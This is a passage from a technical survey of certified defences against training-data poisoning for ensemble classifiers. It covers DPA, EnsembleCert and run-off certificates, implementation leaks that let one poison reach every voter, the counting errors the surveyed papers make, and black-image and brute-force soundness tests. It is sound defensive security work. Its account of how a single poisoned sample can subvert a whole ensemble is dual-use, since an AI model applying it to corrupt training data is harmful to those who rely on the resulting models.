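Ooi's per-input results also cast doubt on the jump of 10 to 21 points that Rezaei and colleagues reported for boosted DPA on CIFAR-10 when $d$ rises from 16 to 32. In Ooi's ensembles with a run-off, doubling $d$ adds only 0.19 points at a budget of 3, 0.05 at 5, 0.16 at 10 and 0.13 at 20. Gains this small are about what averaging over more seeds should produce, and they make an error or an unreported change in the original run more likely. The GTSRB figures can't be used to check this, because the per-input results for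 boosted DPA with a run-off match those without boosting to two decimals at all four budgets, which looks like a copying mistake.

### Voters that withstand more than one label flip

The assumption that one poisoned example controls a voter loosens the guarantee the most, and removing it requires knowing how the voters learn. Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove it for attackers who can change only labels. For each voter $i$ and class $c$, their method, EnsembleCert, needs $\rho_i^c$, the smallest number of label flips in that voter's subset that would make it predict $c$.

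Given these numbers, the defender looks for the smallest number of poisoned training samples that could change the winning class. Suppose five voters classify a photograph, three vote for cat and two for dog, and cat wins ties.

| Voter | Current choice | Flips needed for dog | Flips needed for deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 40 | 12 |
| 2 | cat | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | cat | 60 | 9 |
| 4 | dog | 0 | 30 |
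| 5 | dog | 0 | 30 |

The standard certificate gives a radius of 0, because moving one voter from cat to dog would change the prediction. Any such move takes at least 25 flips. Moving voters 1 and 3 to deer takes only $12 + 9 = 21$ flips and leaves cat with one vote and dog and deer with two each. No attack takes fewer flips, so the prediction withstands 20 flips.

In general, this is a knapsack problem in which the attacker picks one option for each voter. A voter for the winner can stay, switch to the rival, which cuts the winner's lead over the rival by 2, or switch to whichever other class takes the least poisoning, which cuts it by 1. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to compute what each rival needs to overtake the winner, without also requiring that rival to beat every other class, because if a third class ends up on top, making that class the winner would have taken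 no more poisoning. The computation for each rival takes time quadratic in the number of voters.

Finding $\rho_i^c$ for a neural network is the difficult part. The method relies on a known equivalence between infinitely wide networks and kernel methods, which predict by comparing the test input with every training example. With a suitable loss, training such a network amounts to training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin. If its penalty for misclassified training examples is small enough, every example gets the same weight whatever the labels are. The score on a test image is then a sum of the training labels, weighted by similarity to the image. Each flip changes the score by a known amount, so with two classes the attacker does best to flip the most influential labels first, and the defender can count exactly how many flips it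 takes to change the prediction. With more classes, finding the exact count is NP-hard, but the method computes upper and lower bounds that mostly coincide.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the images, so every voter can use features learned without labels from the whole training set. The equivalence between the network and the kernel model is exact only at infinite width. For a real network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, the outputs differ by an amount on the order of $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with high probability. The certificate is therefore exact for the kernel model but only approximate for a finite network trained in its place. The paper also tests finite networks and smoothed linear classifiers as voters, certified by other methods.

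With strongly regularised kernel regression, a second kernel method, the median prediction on CIFAR-10 withstands 219 label flips with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000, which is the 26.5% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. On MNIST, the median is 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images. With the support vector machine, the median on CIFAR-10 hardly depends on the number of partitions.

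A rough calculation explains the flat curve. If each voter sums the influence of its labels, splitting the data into twice as many parts halves the number of flips needed to change a voter and doubles the number of voters the attacker has to change. The two effects cancel until a single flip is enough to change a voter, after which the new certificate gives the same radius as the standard one.

In some experiments, one model trained on all the data beats every ensemble, which is a strong argument against splitting data by default when the voters are already robust. A single support vector machine on CIFAR-10 certifies some images at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels, whereas the standard certificate for 1,000 voters can't exceed 500 flips.

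But the comparison holds the type of voter fixed. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 network voters withstand 392 flips on the median test image with the ordinary certificate, well above the 219 that EnsembleCert reaches with ten strongly regularised voters. In EnsembleCert's own experiments, more partitions help when regularisation is weak. Its result with ten partitions shows that few partitions can be better for voters whose predictions are hard to change, but not that ten partitions beat the best ensemble of a thousand.

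EnsembleCert covers disjoint subsets and plurality votes. Overlap would complicate the knapsack, because one flipped label would count towards the thresholds of $d$ voters at once. The number of flips needed to change several voters would then no longer be the sum of the numbers needed for each.

Ooi's variables $R_{j,t}$ extend the same idea to attackers who insert or remove whole samples. To compute them, Ooi trains each voter with Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks upper and lower limits on every weight of a network under all allowed poisonings. This method currently works only for simple problems, so the test uses half-moons, a synthetic dataset of points in two interleaving arcs. With 50,000 training points and a budget of 20, one model certifies 93.41% of the area, five models certify 87.39% and ten models certify 82.06%, so fewer partitions again give better results.

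However, two figures in that chapter are impossible. With 20 disjoint voters, all trained in the ordinary way, Ooi reports that 81.32% of the area is certified against 20 poisons. The correct figure is zero, because 20 poisons can reach all 20 voters. The corresponding figure with overlapping subsets is 94.49%, but overlap can't raise the radius above $k/2 = 10$. These are the only experiments that combine overlap with individually certified voters, and because of these errors they can't count as evidence that the combination works.

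The 2026 comparison of differential-privacy certificates with plain DPA doesn't show how noise-trained models compare with the strongest ensembles. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* uses twenty voters, each a language model with a billion parameters. At that size, tightening the calculation takes far less compute than training more voters, and one extra certified poison is a tenth of the maximum radius.

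## Mistakes that void the guarantee and tests that expose them

Every certificate described so far assumes a limit on how many voters one poison can reach. The limit is one voter in DPA and $d$ voters with overlapping subsets. If the code lets a poison reach more voters, the code still trains, votes and prints radii, but the guarantee no longer holds. The certified fraction may even go up, because voters that share information are often more accurate. Counting errors are just as hard to notice, because a radius that is too large by one looks like a correct one.

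### How one poison reaches every voter

Levine and Feizi's theorem treats the training data as an unordered set, so reordering it does not count as a change. If the voters are trained on their samples in file order, an attacker can therefore change all of them just by shuffling the file. DPA prevents this by sorting the samples before training.

The random seed determines the initial weights and the random crops of the training images. Setting it only once is not enough if the script trains the voters one after another, because an extra image in the first subset uses up extra random numbers and every later voter gets different numbers. Levine and Feizi set the seed again for each voter.

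Leaving seeds unset is a milder mistake. If each voter draws its seed at random, independently of the data, the theorem still holds for those seeds. But the next training run may give different answers, so the defender can't check a voter by retraining it. Graphics cards can cause the same problem because some operations add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding errors.

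The assignment of samples to buckets is also easy to get wrong. Levine and Feizi's variant for attackers who can only change labels sorts all the images and assigns them to the voters in turn. The subsets then have equal sizes, and the median radius on MNIST with 1,200 voters is 485, compared with 460 when a hash assigns the images. This is safe only because the attacker cannot add images. If they could, sorting would fail in the same way as assigning images by their position in the file.

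Cleaning the whole dataset before splitting it is risky for the same reason. A poison can make a near-duplicate filter remove a clean image from another bucket, so one poison changes two buckets. Removing exact copies is harmless because they have the same hash and land in the same bucket.

Levine and Feizi found a leak of this kind in the training code they built on. The code normalised images with constants from the entire training set, even when training on a small subset, so they recomputed the constants for each subset. One white image among 50,000 shifts the mean brightness by at most 1/50,000 of the full range. That shift probably flips very few votes, but it changes every voter's training data, so the proof no longer bounds the damage.

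If the data is unbounded, a single entry can make a column useless to every voter. For example, an entry of one billion in a column of 50,000 ordinary measurements raises the standard deviation to about 4.5 million, so the ordinary values are almost identical after normalisation.

Preprocessing each image separately is safe. For example, Levine and Feizi applied histogram equalisation to traffic sign images, which evens out the brightness within each image. It raised the median radius with 50 voters from 20 to 23.

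The theorem also requires a fixed learner, hash function and $k$. If the defender picks the learning rate by accuracy on the untrusted data, one poisoned example may change which rate scores best when the scores are close, and so change the rate for every voter. The defender can safely tune each voter's settings on that voter's own subset, because the tuning is then part of a deterministic learner.

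The most tempting mistake is to use shared pretrained features when the attacker can insert images. In the label-only variant, with 50 voters on CIFAR-10, shared features raise the average voter's accuracy from 56.39% to 89.06% and the median radius from 9 to the maximum of 25. The code will report similar numbers against this stronger attacker, but they will be invalid because every poisoned image helps train the features that all voters use. Features from a separate dataset are safe only if the attacker couldn't tamper with that dataset.

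### Testing with one black image

One test finds most of these leaks. The builder trains the ensemble, adds one black image to the top of the file, retrains, and compares each voter's weights bit by bit across the two runs. At most $d$ voters may differ, and they must be among those the spreading rule assigns to that image's bucket.

A black image is a good choice because it sorts first and shifts the mean brightness. Its pixel sum is 0, so DPA puts it in subset 0, whose voter usually trains first. One epoch is normally enough, because most leaks affect the first weight update. Even training 50 voters fully on CIFAR-10 takes about 75 minutes on one graphics card, based on the 1.49 minutes per voter that Levine and Feizi report.

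| Mistake | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training depends on file order | A shuffled copy of the data gives different votes | Shuffle, retrain and expect identical weights |
| Unset seeds or unrepeatable operations | Two identical runs disagree | Train one voter twice |
| One random stream for all voters | Every voter after the first poisoned one changes | Black image |
| Assignment depends on other samples | Almost every voter changes | Black image, or hash a sample alone and again within the full dataset |
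| Shared normalisation constants | Every voter changes slightly | Black image |
| Shared tuning | All voters use a setting chosen on the untrusted data | Trace which data the search reads |
| Shared features | Voters are far more accurate than their share of the data allows | Black image, with the features retrained too |

The black image will probably not change the result of a hyperparameter search or trigger a duplicate filter, so the builder has to find such leaks by reading the code and listing every quantity that it computes from more than one bucket.

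### Errors in the count

The simplest check of the counting uses 50 voters that all choose the same class. The radius must be 25 if that class has the smallest index and 24 otherwise, both for DPA and for FA with $k = 50$, with or without a run-off. If the code returns 26 and 25, it is reporting the smallest harmful budget instead of the radius, as the pseudocode of Rezaei and colleagues does. If it returns 25 for every class, it ignores ties. If it returns 24 for the first class and 25 for the last, it has the tie-break backwards.

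The prediction code can also break ties the wrong way. Code often finds the two finalists by sorting the classes by votes in ascending order and taking the last two. If dog and deer tie for second place, this picks deer, which has the larger index, but the certificate assumes dog.

A radius of 9 covers only four replaced images, because each replacement counts as two poisons. It covers nine label flips if the hash ignores labels, as the pixel sum does, because the relabeled image stays in its bucket and the flip affects only that bucket. If the hash includes the label, a flip can affect two buckets, and the radius covers only four flips.

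Equal scores in the head-to-head vote also need a tie-breaking rule. Ties are rare if the defender stores the raw scores, but common with probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, where a class whose score is more than about 17 below the top one gets a probability of exactly 0. A voter that scores deer far above the other classes may therefore store 0 for both cat and dog, and its preference between them is lost in the run-off.

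When a voter scores both finalists equally, Rezaei and colleagues' definition gives the vote to neither, their prediction algorithm gives it to the runner-up from round one, and their certificate counts it for the predicted class. Using that algorithm with that certificate can break the guarantee. Suppose 31 voters cast ten votes for cat, nine for dog and four each for deer, bird and frog, and the twelve who chose deer, bird or frog score cat and dog equally. The algorithm gives those twelve votes to dog, which wins by 21 to 10, and the certificate gives a radius of 2.

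Now one poison moves a cat voter to dog. Dog leads the first round by ten votes to nine, so cat is the runner-up and receives the twelve tied votes. Cat wins by 21 to 10, even though the poison gave dog an extra vote. To avoid this, the defender can give every tied vote to the class with the smaller index, using one function that both the prediction and the certificate call.

Algorithm 1 in the preprint by Rezaei and colleagues also contains a misprint. It calculates the second finalist's votes as $k$ minus the second finalist's votes, instead of $k$ minus the first finalist's votes. If a programmer copies this line and the variable still holds the first-round count, dog gets $20 - 5 = 15$ votes in the twenty-voter example and beats cat's 14. The two totals then add up to 29, although there are only 20 voters.

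Correcting the variable is not enough when the subsets overlap, because there are $kd$ voters instead of $k$. In the ring of 39 voters, with $k = 13$ and $d = 3$, cat has 29 head-to-head votes against dog. Subtracting 29 from $k$ instead of $kd$ gives dog −16 votes instead of 10, which inflates cat's lead from 19 to 45. The code should always check that the two totals are non-negative and add up to the number of voters.

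### A brute-force soundness test

A tiny ensemble has so few possible votes that a computer can try every attack on it. You can use made-up ballots instead of training models, give the attacker full control of every voter trained on a poisoned bucket, and check that no attack within the certified radius changes the prediction.

```
for ballots in every_combination(voters, possible_ballots):
    winner = predict(ballots)
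    r = certified_radius(ballots)
    for Q in every_choice_of(r, buckets):
        reached = all voters that train on a bucket in Q
        for new in every_combination(reached, possible_ballots):
            attacked = copy of ballots, with new for the reached voters
            assert predict(attacked) == winner
```

The loop only has to test attacks on exactly $r$ buckets, where $r$ is the radius. These attacks include all the smaller ones, because a voter trained on a poisoned bucket can still cast its original vote.

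In a plurality vote, each ballot is a single class, so six voters and three classes give $3^6 = 729$ starting combinations. With $k = 3$ and $d = 2$, the radius is at most 1, and one poisoned bucket can change two voters' ballots. An attack can poison any of six buckets and rewrite the two ballots in nine ways, so the test runs at most $729 \times 54 = 39{,}366$ attacks.

In a run-off, each ballot is a full ranking, and three classes can be ranked in six ways. The test then has $6^6 = 46{,}656$ starting combinations with up to $6 \times 36 = 216$ attacks on each, or at most about 10 million attacks in total. A laptop can check them all in minutes. With six disjoint voters, the radius can reach 3 and the total rises to at most about 200 million, which is manageable in a compiled language.

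With only three classes, no voter can back a fourth, so this small case doesn't test the part of the two-rival power that covers such votes. Four classes have 24 rankings and 191 million starting combinations, too many to test them all, but the builder can test 10,000 random ones with about 35 million attacks.

The test also needs a radius of at least 2 to check whether the code adds up several buckets correctly. Reaching that radius takes ten voters, with $k = 5$ and $d = 2$. The builder should start from nearly unanimous ballots, because random ones seldom have a large radius.

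To check that the test works, the builder can deliberately remove the tie correction from the certificate. Suppose six voters with disjoint training data cast four votes for dog and two for cat. The broken certificate gives a radius of 1, but one poisoned sample can make the tally 3 to 3, and cat wins the tie. The test must fail on this input. To check equal scores too, the ballots have to include rankings that allow ties, and there are 13 of these for three classes.

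The test can also record the smallest budget that changes each prediction. For DPA with a plurality vote, this should be exactly one more than the certified radius. For the run-off and for overlapping subsets, it may be larger, because the certified radius can be smaller than the true one.

The test does not check the assignment of buckets to voters. It can pass even when shared normalisation lets one poison reach every voter, so the builder also needs the black-image test.

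### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The certificate covers all possible attacks within the budget, so a builder can't confirm it by poisoning the real training set with one published attack and finding that the predictions hold. There are about $3 \times 10^{40}$ ways to remove ten of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, before counting any insertions.

Known attacks are much weaker than the proof assumes, so an ensemble whose code mistakenly doubles every certified radius would withstand them as well as a correct one. Wang and colleagues add that the success of many attacks depends heavily on how researchers evaluate them, and that stronger attacks may follow.

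If 10 poisons change a prediction with a certified radius of 12, though, there must be a mistake in the training, the counting or the experiment. The brute-force test checks for such cases directly, skipping the hard part of the attack, which is finding samples that control a voter.

### What a correct certificate does not cover

A certified prediction can be wrong. The benchmark sets the radius of a wrong answer to −1, but a deployed system cannot do this because it has no true labels. If the ensemble classifies a cat as a dog with a radius of 8, the certificate proves only that eight or fewer poisons did not cause the error.

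The certificate also gives no protection against an attacker whose budget exceeds the radius, and such an attacker can make the radius look reassuring. Suppose all 50 voters would have chosen cat, and 40 poisons make 40 of them choose dog. Dog wins by 40 to 10, with a radius of 14. The radius is correct because every training set within 14 changes of the poisoned one also gives dog, but the clean set is 40 changes away. A large radius is therefore not evidence of clean data, and the defender has to estimate the attacker's budget from other information, such as how many samples each source contributed.

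The budget applies to the total number of poisons in the current training set. If a developer adds new data each month, an attacker who inserts three poisons a month will have inserted 36 after a year, which is more than any 50-voter ensemble can certify. Retraining also invalidates the old radii, so the developer has to recompute them from the new votes.
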